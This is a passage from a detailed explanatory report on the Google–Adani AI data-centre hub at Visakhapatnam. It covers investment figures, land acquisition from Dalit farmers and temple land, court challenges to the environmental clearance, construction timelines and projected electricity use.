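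If Singh is right, the buildings for a full gigawatt would account for 80% to 86% of the Rs 87,520 crore at which the state valued the project. The state's figure would then include much less for computers than the limit on the construction-tax refund seemed to suggest. Adani's spending could also make up most of the investment required for Raiden's incentives, if the state counts what partners spend. It may well do so, since Raiden wants its partners to share the incentives.

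Another Adani company, Adani Energy Solutions, won an Rs 8,500 crore power transmission project near the city in July, according to IANS's *Adani Energy Solutions wins Rs 8,500 crore transmission project* (2026). This should not be counted in the hub's budget, because the lines are mainly for planned hydrogen and ammonia plants and the company won the work through competitive bidding under a central government scheme.

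### Inside the $15 billion or on top of it?

It is unclear whether Google's $15 billion includes Adani's money. Google presented the sum as its own investment, and a company would not normally count its landlord's spending as its own. If the sum is Google's alone, the up to $5 billion from AdaniConneX would bring the hub's total closer to $20 billion. But the Adani Group's announcement, issued the same day as Google's, describes the hub itself as an investment of about $15 billion, carried out with AdaniConneX and Airtel, so the total may include the partners' money.

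It is probably a coincidence that the state's $10 billion and Adani's $5 billion add up to Google's $15 billion. Singh gave Adani's figure as an upper limit six weeks after Google's announcement, and the state's chief minister had said that Google increased the amount from $10 billion to $15 billion.

If Google counts only its own spending towards the $15 billion, rent would make up a small part of it by 2030. Rent that yielded a 12% return on the first phase would be about $370 million to $400 million a year. AdaniConneX expects to have the 400 megawatts running within two and a half years of July 2026, so Google would pay roughly two years of rent within the pledge period, or about $0.8 billion, plus any contribution to running costs.

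Google's pledge is about the right size to fill the first phase, the 400 megawatts under contract, with AI chips. Subtracting $2 billion for renewable energy (the figure in the July 2025 plan) and $0.8 billion for rent from the $15 billion leaves about $12 billion. That is $30 billion per gigawatt, not far below the $35 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia's products cost. If Google's total includes the $3.3 billion of construction instead of the rent, $9.7 billion remains, or about $24 billion per gigawatt. Spending on cables would reduce both results a little.

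### Airtel and Nxtra

Airtel's part is less well defined than Adani's. According to TelecomTalk (2025), Airtel and Google plan to set up a data centre and a cable landing station for Google's new undersea cables, and Airtel will build fibre networks within the city and to other cities. Airtel's data-centre company, Nxtra, is co-developing the hub. In October 2026 PTI reported that Airtel was investing in fibre and in cable landing facilities at Rambilli, but gave no amount.

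Airtel has announced a data centre but has not named a site or a budget for it. Adani has a contract, and its companies hold all three campuses. Neither the December 2025 order nor the August 2026 one gave land to Airtel or Nxtra. Nxtra might rent part of a campus from Adani or build elsewhere.

### The criticism that Adani benefits through Google's name

Critics object that the state courted Google but handed public land to Adani. The strongest version of this objection comes from Rajshekhar (2026), who argues in *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres* that foreign technology companies are passing over India's established data-centre operators for powerful newcomers who can secure land, power and water. Rajshekhar describes the state's Rs 22,000 crore of incentives as going to the "Google-Adani data centres" and warns that the public will bear costs such as new power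 lines and water supply.

AdaniConneX advertises much the same thing as a strength. In its annual report, it offers customers help with "land aggregation" and "power availability" through the wider Adani Group, and says this reduces the risk of expanding in India. Google would have needed someone to do this work, and few Indian companies build all of power plants, transmission lines and data centres. The choice of Adani therefore has a business explanation, though this doesn't settle who should receive the subsidy.

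The Human Rights Forum (HRF), a civil rights organisation in the region, complains that a single one-gigawatt Google project has become two Adani facilities of one gigawatt each, at Tarluvada and Rambilli, as South First reported in April 2026. With about half a gigawatt more at Adavivaram, Adani's sites could hold 2.5 gigawatts, while Google's contract with AdaniConneX covers 400 megawatts. Google may take much of the rest in later phases. If it does not, Adani would have well-connected land that it obtained at Google's request, and could rent space there to other customers. It is not publicly known whether the agreements reserve the sites for Google. HRF and another group, UFRTI, have asked the state to publish its memorandum of understanding with the company.

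The state has defended the arrangement mainly by pointing to the income it will bring. The News Minute's *Andhra HC tells state govt to ensure all clearances* reports that, in a High Court case over the temple-owned Adavivaram site, the state's lawyer said the deal would earn the temple about Rs 26 crore a year. The tax registration rule in the August order serves a similar purpose. Neither the temple's income nor the tax rule explains why Adani should hold the land. The state's formal reason is that Raiden requested it.

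Google and Adani call the arrangement a partnership but have not explained how they will share the incentives. When they announced it, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said working with Adani would bring Google's resources "closer to communities and customers". Singh told investors in July that large cloud customers do not automatically bring higher returns, which partly answers the suspicion that Adani has won an unusually profitable contract.

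Even if Adani's companies collect the subsidy, they may not keep it. Google is a large customer with other places to build, so it could have bargained for a lower rent that reflects the free or cheaper inputs. In that case, much of the benefit would go to Google. The rent would show who benefits, but neither company has published the contract that sets it.

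## The three sites and the dispute over land

Until recently, other people depended on much of the land that Adani's companies now hold at Visakhapatnam. At Tarluvada, the largest campus, the state took over fields that it had given to Dalit families about fifty years earlier. (Dalits are the communities that the caste system ranked lowest and treated as untouchable.) At Adavivaram, the land belongs to a Hindu temple, and opponents have gone to court over both the land and the campus's environmental clearance. Neither dispute had ended at the last reported hearings, in September and October 2026.

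### Where the campuses are

Tarluvada is a village outside Visakhapatnam. The Wire reports that it is known for its marigolds, jasmine and roses. Farmers there also grew cashews, mangoes and vegetables.

The Adavivaram campus covers land in two villages, Adavivaram and Mudasarlova, near the hill temple of Simhachalam. The campus is next to a drinking-water reservoir and less than a kilometre from the Kambalakonda Wildlife Sanctuary, home to leopards and pangolins.

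Rambilli is in neighbouring Anakapalli district, close to a naval submarine base. It has attracted much less attention than the other two sites, and it is unclear what stood there or how the state obtained the land. Arab News' *Local fears mount as construction begins on Google's India AI hub* describes the wider area as forested and hilly, with farming villages and small fishing settlements.

### From 480 acres to 601

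The October 2025 order offered Raiden 480 acres, according to the PTI report in The Week. In February 2026 the state raised this to 601.4 acres, with the largest increase at Tarluvada. *Andhra Pradesh Approves 600+ Acres for Google AI Data Center Development* (Devi, 2026) gives the earlier figure for Adavivaram as 200 acres. PTI's figure of 120 must be correct, because with 200 the three sites would total 560 acres rather than 480.

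On 26 September 2026, a registrar's office in Visakhapatnam district completed the sale deeds for Tarluvada and Rambilli. Andhrajyothy reported that the state had allotted 160 acres at Adavivaram on a lease. That land comes under the endowments department, which oversees temple property.

| Acres | October 2025 | February 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada | 200 | 266.6 | 266.69, sold |
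| Rambilli | 160 | 175 | 159.24, sold |
| Adavivaram and Mudasarlova | 120 | 160 | 160, leased |
| Total | 480 | 601.4 | 585.93 |

The February figures for the three sites add up to 601.6 acres, slightly more than the official total, probably because of rounding. The September total is about 15.5 acres below the approved total, and all of the shortfall is at Rambilli.

The 15 acres added to Rambilli's allotment in February are almost certainly for a cable landing station, though no official has confirmed this. The October order set aside up to 15 acres for one, on top of the 480, and Airtel is investing in cable landing facilities at Rambilli. The September deed covers roughly the original 160 acres, so the cable plot probably either had not yet been transferred or will go to a different company.

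In August, the state agreed to lease 5.84 acres of city land at Adavivaram. This appears to be in addition to the 160 acres there, since reports describe all 160 as temple land. Including it would bring the land sold or leased to about 592 acres and the approved total to about 607.

### Who farmed the land at Tarluvada

The state acquired 308 acres at Tarluvada and declared the acquisition complete in February 2026. The Federal breaks the area down into 110.61 acres of assigned land, 102 acres of vacant land, 89 acres of "encroached" land and 7 acres that nobody claimed.

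In the 1970s Andhra Pradesh gave landless Dalit families about two acres each of assigned land, under a title known as a D-patta. *Tarluvada IT Hub* (Yasaswini, 2026), an opinion article critical of the project, explains that a 1977 law barred the transfer of such land to keep it off the market. The ban protected poor families from richer buyers, but it did not stop the state from taking the land back.

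Estimates of how much land Dalit families lost range from about 110 acres to more than 200. Arab News gives about 200 acres, and Land Conflict Watch, a group that tracks land disputes, counts about 204 acres of D-patta (assigned) and unrecorded land. The estimates probably differ mainly because of land that people farmed without a title, which officials call encroached. Assigned and encroached land total just under 200 acres, close to the higher estimates.

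The published compensation rates are for D-patta land, so it is unclear what the state paid, if anything, to families who had farmed for years without papers.

About 41 of the 308 acres are not part of the campus, and neither the state nor the companies have explained what this land is for. Some of it may be for the plots that villagers say the state offered as part of their compensation.

Land Conflict Watch has also found that the project's filings contradict the state's own expert committee on how much of the Tarluvada site overlaps with reserve forest, which the forest department protects. As of October 2026, the discrepancy remained unresolved in the public record.

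### Compensation

The state acquired the farmland, and its land agency, APIIC, allotted the campus to Adani Infra. The farmers therefore dealt with the government rather than with Google or Adani, and the companies bought the land from the state at a discount.

The state first offered Rs 17 lakh (1.7 million rupees) per acre for D-patta land and raised this to Rs 20 lakh after farmers objected. Yasaswini reports that actual payments were about two and a half times the higher rate, or Rs 50 lakh per acre. Such a multiple is normal in India, where the 2013 land acquisition law sets compensation at no less than twice the land's assessed value. A farmer who gave up 4.08 acres told The Federal that Rs 50 lakh had been promised.

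Some villagers say the state later cut the payment from Rs 50 lakh to Rs 40 lakh per acre and offered 20 cents of land (a fifth of an acre) in place of the other Rs 10 lakh. That values the returned land at Rs 50 lakh per acre, the same as the farmland. The returned land would be worth more than the Rs 10 lakh if it had a road and permission to build, but could be worth less if it were remote.

AFP's interview with Chandala Sadamma, a 50-year-old farmer, supports the lower cash figure. In the AFP story, carried by New Vision as *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026), Sadamma describes losing two acres of mango and cashew trees. The payment was a little over $82,000, or about Rs 37 lakh per acre at 90 rupees to the dollar and Rs 40 lakh if AFP converted at about 98. A payment of Rs 50 lakh per acre would imply a rate of about 122, which is much too high. AFP did not name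 Sadamma's village, but the crops and the price both fit Tarluvada.

Sadamma told AFP that "without showing any respect, they took the land and we accepted it". The complaint is about how the company and the state behaved as well as about money. Farmers like Sadamma can appear in official records as willing participants even if they felt they had no choice.

Even at Rs 50 lakh an acre, compensation for all 308 acres would come to Rs 154 crore, less than 0.2% of the Rs 87,520 crore at which the state valued the project. The state or the companies could have paid the farmers several times as much with little effect on the hub's finances.

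For the families, though, the sums are large. Jacobin's *The Human Cost of Google’s AI Expansion* (2026) shows P. Bangarama outside a house the family is building with its compensation. The Andhra Pradesh government told AFP that it is also building homes for people who lived on the site and handing them over, but did not say how many. Families who farmed at Tarluvada but lived elsewhere would presumably not qualify.

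Money is a poor replacement for a farm if the family can't buy another one nearby. E. Ashok Kumar, head of the local property developers' association, told AFP that land prices have risen by more than 45% on average since the city unveiled its development plans. Former farmers now have to buy in a market where the data centres have helped raise prices. They have also lost land that produced food and income every year and that they could pass on to their children. Yasaswini argues that a contract job or a small shop does not make up for this, because a shop needs skills and steady customers.

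### Did the farmers agree?

Officials point out that 51 holders of assigned land consented in writing. That could be almost all of them, since the 110.61 acres would have belonged to about 55 families if each still held about two acres. But some holdings were larger, and others may have been divided among heirs over fifty years. The 51 also exclude people without titles, who had no assigned land to give up.

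Critics doubt the signatures were freely given. Activists told Arab News that the families had been pressured to sell, and Yasaswini cites similar accounts from The Wire and BehanBox, a news site that covers women's lives. In April 2026 the Communist Party of India (Marxist), an opposition party, protested that police had detained leaders who went to meet the Tarluvada farmers. The farmers also knew the government had already approved the project, which made it hard for them to refuse.

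The Federal reports that most farmers opposed the project at first, then took the government's offer and stopped protesting, while a group of Dalit farmers held out. The holdouts said they had been protesting for three months. Pyla Kondamma, a farmer and former head of the village council, told journalists that neither the state nor Google would get her land. In BehanBox's *The Data Center Has Taken Everything*, two Dalit women from Andhra Pradesh describe their fight for their rights.

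Both accounts can be true. Many families probably took the money because they expected to lose the land either way, and the higher payment shows that their resistance had some effect. The clearest failing is in the acquisition process. The Human Rights Forum (HRF), which has led much of the opposition, calls it opaque and says the community was not meaningfully consulted. The state could answer part of this criticism by publishing the terms it offered each group of farmers.

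BehanBox (2026) describes Visakhapatnam as part of a wider pattern. It studied data-centre projects in Andhra Pradesh, Telangana, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu, and found that state governments used regulatory loopholes to transfer land from Dalit farmers, informal settlers, and farming, fishing and forest communities to companies. Earlier technology parks also displaced farmers, but they were mostly in designated industrial belts at the edges of big cities. The newer projects are spreading into farmland and environmentally sensitive areas, and BehanBox cites Adavivaram as an example.

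### The temple's land at Adavivaram

The 160 acres at Adavivaram belong to the Simhachalam temple, a major shrine of the Hindu god Vishnu. APIIC allotted the land to the project in April 2026, and Adani Infra's site company then leased it. The state had included Adavivaram in its offer to Raiden six months before the allotment.

The allotment drew national attention in July, when the singer Chinmayi Sripaada shared a Frontline magazine article about it. She suggested that people who ignored the environmental harm of data centres might care about temple land. The News Minute reported that the digital wing of the Telugu Desam Party, which leads the state government, published a rebuttal on X. A campaign called Stop Dirty Data Centers then questioned the project's benefits and transparency.

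Critics argue that the hills around the shrine are sacred and that temple property should not be used commercially. The environmental activist Bolisetty Satyanarayana has asked the Andhra Pradesh High Court to restore the land to the temple. The government replies that the temple still owns the land because the state arranged a lease, not a transfer. It adds that the temple would receive about Rs 26 crore a year in income.

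That income is about Rs 16 lakh per acre a year. In about three years the temple would collect as much per acre as Tarluvada farmers received for giving up their land permanently, and it would still own its land. The comparison shows how much better it can be for an owner to lease land to a data centre than to sell it, but it does not prove that the farmers were underpaid, because land at Adavivaram is closer to the city and probably worth much more.

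The government's reply is strong on money but weaker on the religious objection, because a data centre would still occupy the land for the length of the lease. It is for the High Court to decide whether the law allows this use of the temple's land.

### The High Court case

Satyanarayana's case is a public interest litigation, a case that Indian citizens can bring on behalf of the public. Satyanarayana is asking the court to cancel both the land allotment and the environmental clearance, according to The New Indian Express' *PIL filed in Andhra Pradesh HC against allotment of temple land* (2026), published on 1 July.

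At a hearing on 24 August, Satyanarayana argued that the government had done no environmental impact studies and asked the court to halt construction until it had. The petition warns of irreversible damage to the nearby forest and reservoir. It also disputes the government's claim that the project would strengthen India's digital economy, saying the data centres would not store or process Indian data. That contradicts Google's plan to use the hub for products such as Search and YouTube, which have hundreds of millions of Indian users.

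The state's lawyer told the judges that the government was taking "care and caution" to stay within the law and protect the environment. Pratap reports in *Google-Adani data centre will not affect environment* that the court recorded this assurance and gave the state and its agencies about a week to file written replies. The assurance is general, and the court did not test it against evidence in its order.

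The case was still open in mid-September. *PIL In AP High Court Challenges Google-Adani Data Centre Project At Visakhapatnam* (Verma, 2026) described the same challenges to the allotment and the clearance. The court has told the state to ensure the project has all its clearances, but is not known to have stopped the work or ruled on the temple's land.

### The environmental clearance

A large building project in India needs environmental clearance before construction starts. The central government assesses the projects with the greatest potential impact, known as Category A. The State Environment Impact Assessment Authority (SEIAA) decides on Category B projects with advice from an expert committee. Category B1 projects need a full environmental impact assessment, while B2 projects do not.

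India has no separate environmental clearance category for data centres. In August 2026 a junior environment minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the upper house of parliament that they are cleared as construction projects. The News Minute's *No separate environmental clearance framework for AI data centres* reports that the central government does not plan to change this. The rules therefore treat a data centre much like an office block, although it uses far more electricity and runs cooling equipment and backup generators.

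SEIAA cleared the Adavivaram campus on 10 June 2026 as a B2 construction project. If that classification was correct, the project did not need a full impact study. This probably explains why Satyanarayana could say there had been no impact study while the state insisted it had followed the law.

Boddu Ganga Rao, a former city councillor, is challenging that label at the National Green Tribunal, India's specialist environmental court. He argues that the central government should have assessed the campus because it is so close to the Kambalakonda sanctuary. His appeal puts the site 750 metres from the sanctuary and 470 metres from the "eco-sensitive zone", a buffer around the sanctuary where the government restricts development. AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the distance to the sanctuary as 860 metres. The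 figures may come from different points on the boundary, and the difference is too small to affect the argument.

The appeal, as Thyagarajan describes it, makes several other claims:

- Digging could block seven natural streams that feed the Mudasarlova reservoir, and nobody carried out an independent study of the water catchment.
- On 8 May, a month before the clearance, a forest officer allowed the clearing of growth across the 160 acres without the approvals that forest law requires.
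- The assessment did not properly consider noise in nearby residential areas or the project's demand for power and water.
- The state's expert committee examined the proposal in a single sitting.

The tribunal has not ruled on these allegations. The complaint about the category could be the most damaging because it challenges SEIAA's authority to give the clearance. If the tribunal agreed, it could cancel the clearance and require a new assessment by the central government, which could take many months. The claims about streams and noise would be easier to address with extra studies or conditions.

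In the latest known stage of the appeal, the tribunal asked the central government in mid-October to respond and set the next hearing for 26 October. By August, HRF had brought three cases of its own to the tribunal. Google told Reuters that the project would follow applicable law.

A defeat at Adavivaram would hurt the project but not end it. The campus has a planned capacity of 512 megawatts, but it has about as much land as Rambilli and less than Tarluvada. Those two sites do not depend on the temple's lease or the Adavivaram clearance. Google and Adani could probably move some planned buildings to those sites, though this would take time and might need new approvals.

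### The demand for a moratorium

HRF and other activists want a halt to new data centres across Andhra Pradesh until independent studies of their environmental and social effects are published. About 150 people attended a meeting in Visakhapatnam where HRF's Gutta Rohith asked why Google could not build on the long American coast instead.

Other critics would accept the data centres under stricter conditions. Speakers at a meeting organised by Green Visakha said they supported investment but wanted an independent review of all the proposed sites together. Free Press Journal's *Vizag's 6,500MW AI Data Centre Push* puts the combined capacity of those proposals at nearly 6,500 megawatts, more than six times Google's planned gigawatt. That total is a good argument for a joint review, because data centres that each have an acceptable effect on the grid or a river basin could still overload it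 together, and separate clearances can easily miss this.

A statewide moratorium would be much broader, delaying projects in places with plenty of water and spare land as well as those beside a reservoir. The state government shows no sign of agreeing to one. Its technology minister, Nara Lokesh, told AFP in February that the government would carry out its investment agreements at a pace "the country has never seen".

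Google says it has already done the studies. Alexander Smith told AFP, in an interview carried by The New Indian Express, that independent assessments of the electricity grid, water, ecology, noise and other subjects take place 12 to 24 months before a project begins. He said one finding from Visakhapatnam, that the local watershed was under pressure, had influenced Google's choice of cooling system.

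Google does not appear to have published the assessments for Visakhapatnam. Smith mentioned the water finding without citing a report, and activists were still demanding published studies when the interview appeared. The companies' applications for environmental clearance are separate documents, and at least some of them are public, since HRF has quoted from papers the companies submitted.

Construction began in April 2026, so assessments done 12 to 24 months earlier would date from April 2024 to April 2025, before the state enlarged the sites by a quarter in February 2026. Unless Google updated them, they may describe a smaller project than the one now being built. Smith's list of subjects also did not include the effect on people who lose their land, which is part of what the activists want studied.

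Google has run into a similar problem in Finland, where, according to AFP, an authority recently ordered a halt to work on two of its data-centre sites until the company completes mandatory environmental assessments. At Adavivaram, the B2 label removed the need for a full assessment, so opponents can force one only if they persuade a court that the label was wrong.

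## Construction, equipment and opening dates

According to the latest reports, from October 2026, work on Google's AI hub had reached the earth-moving stage, and no data-centre building was known to be standing on any of the three campuses. Google expects to open the first phase in late 2028 and to finish the rest by about August 2031, eight months after its spending pledge ends. AdaniConneX has a contract to build the first 400 megawatts. A computer-assembly plant, a warehouse park and the rest of the planned gigawatt of capacity are at earlier stages.

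### What has been built so far

Google broke ground at Tarluvada, the largest campus, on 28 April 2026. AdaniConneX and Airtel's Nxtra will lead construction of the buildings and the infrastructure that connects them, according to Google Cloud's *Google Breaks Ground on India AI Hub* (2026). Google and the state held a conference for suppliers, where Google promised to consider local firms first for some of the work.

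AsiaOne reported that Reuters reporters visited Tarluvada on 3 August and found a hillside above the site stripped to red earth and cut into terraces, with earthmovers still at work. In October, an AFP story in The New Indian Express described excavators clearing forest and farmland. AFP treated the hub as a single 600-acre site, so the excavators could have been at any of the campuses. They may have been at Tarluvada, because Chandala Sadamma, the farmer who probably comes from there, spoke of red-earth scars where mango and cashew trees had stood.

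There is less evidence of work at the other two campuses. The Adavivaram campus has environmental clearance, but opponents are challenging it in two courts. At Rambilli, Adani's site company took title to the land only in late September. In mid-October PTI still described the Tarluvada and Adavivaram campuses as "planned".

Levelling the ground is an early stage of building a data centre. Builders then lay foundations, put up the shell, install the electrical and cooling equipment and connect the site to the grid. Technicians bring in the computers near the end and test everything together. Most of the cost and many of the likely delays come in these later stages, so six months of digging is weak evidence that the hub will open on time.

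### When the first phase will open

Google's Alexander Smith gave the most detailed schedule. In Business Standard's *Google eyes first phase of Vizag AI hub by 2028* (2026), published on 27 August, he said Google hoped to finish building the first phase within the next 24 to 30 months and start initial operations soon afterwards. That would put completion between late August 2028 and late February 2029, counting from the interview.

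According to the same article, the first phase is expected to be operational by late 2028. The builders would have to finish within about 28 months to meet that date, so they would miss it if construction took the longest time in Smith's range. The two statements are more consistent if Smith was counting from the groundbreaking in April, which would put the end of construction between April and October 2028.

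Chief minister N. Chandrababu Naidu has been pushing for an earlier opening. At the groundbreaking, he urged the companies to finish by September 2028, according to CIO Insider's *Andhra CM Naidu Lays Foundation for Google AI Data Centre, Vizag* (2026). *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026) reports that on 12 November he told an investment summit in Visakhapatnam that the data centre would be completed and inaugurated on 15 August 2028. That date, India's Independence Day, is 12 days before the earliest date in Smith's range if the range starts from the interview.

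Construction Digital's *Google's Mega AI Hub Build Propelling India's Tech Growth* gives an even earlier date, with the chips and the undersea cable gateway expected to be in place by July 2028. It does not attribute the date to Google or a contractor.

| Who gave the date | When | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Naidu | 28 April 2026 | finished by September 2028 |
| Adani Enterprises, half-owner of the builder | 29 July 2026 | 400 MW running by about January 2029 |
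| Construction Digital | August 2026 | chips and cable gateway by July 2028 |
| Smith, for Google | 27 August 2026 | operating by late 2028 |
| Naidu | 12 November 2026 | completed and inaugurated on 15 August 2028 |

The dates from Google and Adani deserve the most weight, because these companies have to order the equipment and build the site. Naidu can set a date for a ceremony but has less control over when the computers start running. He also has a reason to want an early opening, because a state election is due in 2029.

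Both timetables could still hold if Naidu inaugurates a finished building in August 2028 and the computers start running a few months later. But AdaniConneX has never built anything this large, and Smith told Business Standard that the first building is often "the most expensive and slowest", so a start in early 2029 would not be surprising.

Smith said Google was trying to bring the cables, power generation, transmission lines and data centres together "at the right time". A delay to the grid connection could leave a completed data centre idle.

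### How much will open in 2028

The first phase has a planned capacity of 400 megawatts, out of one gigawatt for the whole project. That figure comes from AdaniConneX's order, which Outlook Business identifies as the first phase. Google told AFP, in an interview carried by The New Indian Express, that it does not disclose capacity for individual sites.

Google could open the first phase in 2028 with much less than 400 megawatts running. The hub will have several buildings across its three campuses, and Smith's remark about the first building suggests Google will finish them one after another. One working building would be enough for Google to say it had opened on time. Adani's target of about January 2029 is more demanding because it covers all 400 megawatts.

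The first phase will probably be at Tarluvada, where Google held the groundbreaking and Reuters saw the earthworks. Neither company appears to have confirmed the location.

The timing of Airtel's data centre is less clear. Gopal Vittal, Bharti Airtel's executive vice chairman, told Business Today (2026) that it would be purpose-built and paired with the cable landing station. Airtel's landing facilities are at Rambilli, so the data centre may be there too. It is unclear whether its capacity would count towards Google's gigawatt.

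### Finishing the rest of the gigawatt

Smith said Google hoped to have every phase running "over the next five years", which means by about August 2031. Construction Digital describes a four-year programme, which would end in 2030 if it began with the groundbreaking. Smith's estimate is the better guide because it comes from Google.

On that estimate, the companies have about 32 months from the groundbreaking to the end of 2028 to complete 400 megawatts, and another 32 months to complete the remaining 600. They would have to build the later phases half as fast again:

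400 megawatts ÷ 32 months = 12.5 megawatts a month

600 megawatts ÷ 32 months = 18.75 megawatts a month

That is plausible because builders can reuse an earlier design and start work on the later phases before the first one opens. Smith expects the speed of the later phases to depend on what Google learns from the first.

Finishing by the end of 2030, within the period of the $15 billion pledge, would be much harder. The builders would have 24 months after the first phase to add the other 600 megawatts, or 25 megawatts a month, twice the pace of the first phase. If they worked steadily towards August 2031, about 150 megawatts would open after the pledge period. Google would probably pay for some of that capacity before 2031, since it has to buy equipment in advance, but some of the spending could come after the five years.

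The five-year estimate also assumes "no further expansion". Adani's sites could hold about 2.5 gigawatts, so Google has room to add more.

A larger project could need new environmental approvals. According to The News Minute, two of the data-centre parks have clearance for about 149,000 square metres of floor space each, just under the 150,000-square-metre limit for their category. They are probably Tarluvada and Rambilli, because Adavivaram received its clearance later. A small extension could push either park over the limit and into a category with stricter checks, possibly including a public consultation. The planned gigawatt of capacity may fit within the approved floor space and so be unaffected.

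### Which chips Google will install

Construction Digital expects the hub to train and run AI models on both Google's own TPUs and graphics processing units (GPUs), whose market Nvidia dominates. The mix makes commercial sense because Google can run Gemini and its other products on TPUs, while many cloud customers have software written for Nvidia's chips and would rather not adapt it.

Google has not said which chips it will install or how many. It may not have decided, since companies usually install chips shortly before a building opens.

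Advanced AI chips of either kind can fall under US export controls, which restrict where companies may send them. Google has not publicly named these controls as an obstacle to the hub, and Construction Digital does not mention them.

### The rack-assembly plant

On 1 December 2026, Google and the state government announced a plant in Visakhapatnam for rack-scale integration. Workers there will combine accelerators (chips designed for AI), cooling equipment and networking gear into complete racks, The New Indian Express reported. A rack is a tall metal cabinet that holds computers, and the chips in a modern AI rack are wired together so closely that they work almost as one machine.

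A finished AI rack is heavy and easily damaged, so it is simpler to ship the parts and assemble them near the data centres. Technicians can also test a rack and replace faulty parts before it reaches the campus. The stated purpose of local assembly is to give the hub reliable access to advanced hardware.

At the groundbreaking in April, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, urged Google to consider making servers, GPUs and chips in the country. The plant will partly meet the request for servers by assembling them, but it will not make chips, and the most valuable parts will almost certainly still come from abroad.

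Google does not appear to have published the plant's cost, size or opening date. To supply the first phase, the plant would need to be working by about mid-2028. If it is late, Google could import finished racks, so the data centres need not be delayed.

Adani Enterprises has a similar plan. Earlier in 2026, it agreed with the American contract manufacturer Jabil to set up a business in India to make AI racks, servers, networking equipment and cooling systems, according to Free Press Journal's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil Partner To Build AI Data Centre Infrastructure Manufacturing Platform*. The two companies would be obvious candidates to run or supply Google's plant, but no company has announced a link between the projects.

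### The logistics park

The December announcement also included a logistics hub that Google is developing with EcoBox Industrials, a property developer. *Andhra Pradesh government allots 91 acres for logistics park* (Peri, 2026) reported that the state had already approved 91.38 acres for the hub in July at Kanamam, a village in Visakhapatnam district.

EcoBox is to pay Rs 55 lakh per acre, or about Rs 50 crore in total, and plans to invest Rs 1,008 crore in the park. The planned investment is about $112 million at 90 rupees to the dollar, less than 1% of Google's pledge. Google chose EcoBox as its preferred developer, but it is unclear whether Google will provide any of the money.

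The park will have about 1.95 million square feet of floor space:

| Building | Floor space |
|---|---|
| Three warehouse blocks | 1,468,000 sq ft |
| Light manufacturing | 242,000 sq ft |
| Data centre and related activities | 190,000 sq ft |
| Administration | 45,000 sq ft |

This is more than the floor space cleared for either of the two data-centre parks described by The News Minute, which is about 1.6 million square feet each. Google will need to store equipment before installing it, but the warehouses are also meant for other companies, including online retailers and car-makers.

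The light manufacturing block could house the rack-assembly plant. Google calls the plant a "specialised light manufacturing facility", and putting it beside the warehouses would reduce transport. The companies have not confirmed this location. The state has also allowed five to seven acres of the park to be used for networking equipment.

The state's order gives Google options without obliging it to use the park. Google plans to take space in phases, "subject to the execution of final agreements", which were still pending in July. Once the park is operating, Google will have the first chance to buy all or part of it. If Google does not need the later buildings, EcoBox can lease or sell the space to others. EcoBox therefore bears most of the risk of building too much. By December Google was "working with" the developer, but it is unclear from that wording whether they had signed the final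 agreements.

### Who will use the computers

Much of the hub's computing power will probably go to Google's own products. Smith told Dhruvaraj that these include Search, YouTube, Gemini, Maps, and Google's voice and translation services. Google will also rent capacity to cloud customers. Its blog post on the start of construction mentions startups and large companies, but Google did not name any that had signed up.

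Smith named Sarvam AI as one Indian organisation that could benefit. The startup builds Indian-language technology using Gemma, a family of models that Google lets others download and adapt. Smith said more computing capacity would help developers make voice tools for India's 22 officially recognised languages. Voice tools benefit from local computers because people notice even a short delay in a conversation.

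The other is Aravind Eye Hospital, which works with Google to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, with AI. Smith said the clinical breakthrough already exists and that India now needs more local infrastructure to extend screening from one hospital to hundreds.

Eye screening is a weak argument for a data centre of this size. Checking a photograph of an eye takes very little computing power, and Google already has cloud regions in Mumbai and the Delhi area. A hospital that wants to start screening is more likely to lack cameras, trained staff or doctors to treat the patients it identifies. Demand for a gigawatt of computing capacity is more likely to come from Gemini, Search and large cloud customers.

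Neither Sarvam nor Aravind is known to have a contract for capacity at Visakhapatnam. Both already work with Google and could use its existing data centres in the meantime.

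## Electricity, cooling and water

If Google's AI hub draws its planned gigawatt around the clock, it will use about a tenth as much electricity as Andhra Pradesh uses now. Google has promised to pay for the hub's own power lines and to add clean generation nearby, but has not named the plants that will supply the hub. Water should be a smaller problem than many residents fear, because Google plans to cool the hub with air. The water use listed in the approval papers is a small fraction of what evaporative cooling would need.

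### How much electricity the hub will use

A site that runs at one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of the year uses:

1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours

Large data centres seldom draw their full rated power all year, because operators keep some capacity in reserve and install servers in batches. At 75% of full power, a reasonable guess for a busy site, the project would use about 6.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, compared with roughly 80 billion for Andhra Pradesh.

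| | Full power all year | At 75% | 75% figure as a share of state use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 400 MW | 3.5 billion kWh | 2.6 billion kWh | 3% |
| Planned hub, 1,000 MW | 8.76 billion kWh | 6.6 billion kWh | 8% |
| All the power the campuses have requested, 2,138 MW | 18.7 billion kWh | 14 billion kWh | 18% |

These are estimates because Google does not disclose the power capacity of individual sites. The state's order says only "more than 1,000" megawatts.

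Indian reports have compared the hub's electricity use with Mumbai's, and Yo Vizag's *Andhra Pradesh govt allocates 480 acres for Adani-Google AI data centre* puts it at half. Mumbai uses roughly 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so half is slightly more than a one-gigawatt hub would use at full power all year. At 75% of full power, the hub would use about a third as much as the city.

The comparison works better if the gigawatt describes only the computers. Engineers measure the extra electricity for cooling and other equipment using power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total consumption divided by what its computers use. Mongabay-India's *India bets on data centres even as water energy use concerns mount* (2026) gives a usual range of 1 to 2, where lower is better. Sharad Agarwal, who runs the Indian data-centre company Sify, told Mongabay-India that the newest cooling methods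 are bringing the ratio close to 1.3. A gigawatt of computers running at 75% with a PUE of 1.3 would use about 8.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, almost the same as the calculation above.

### Why the campuses asked for two gigawatts

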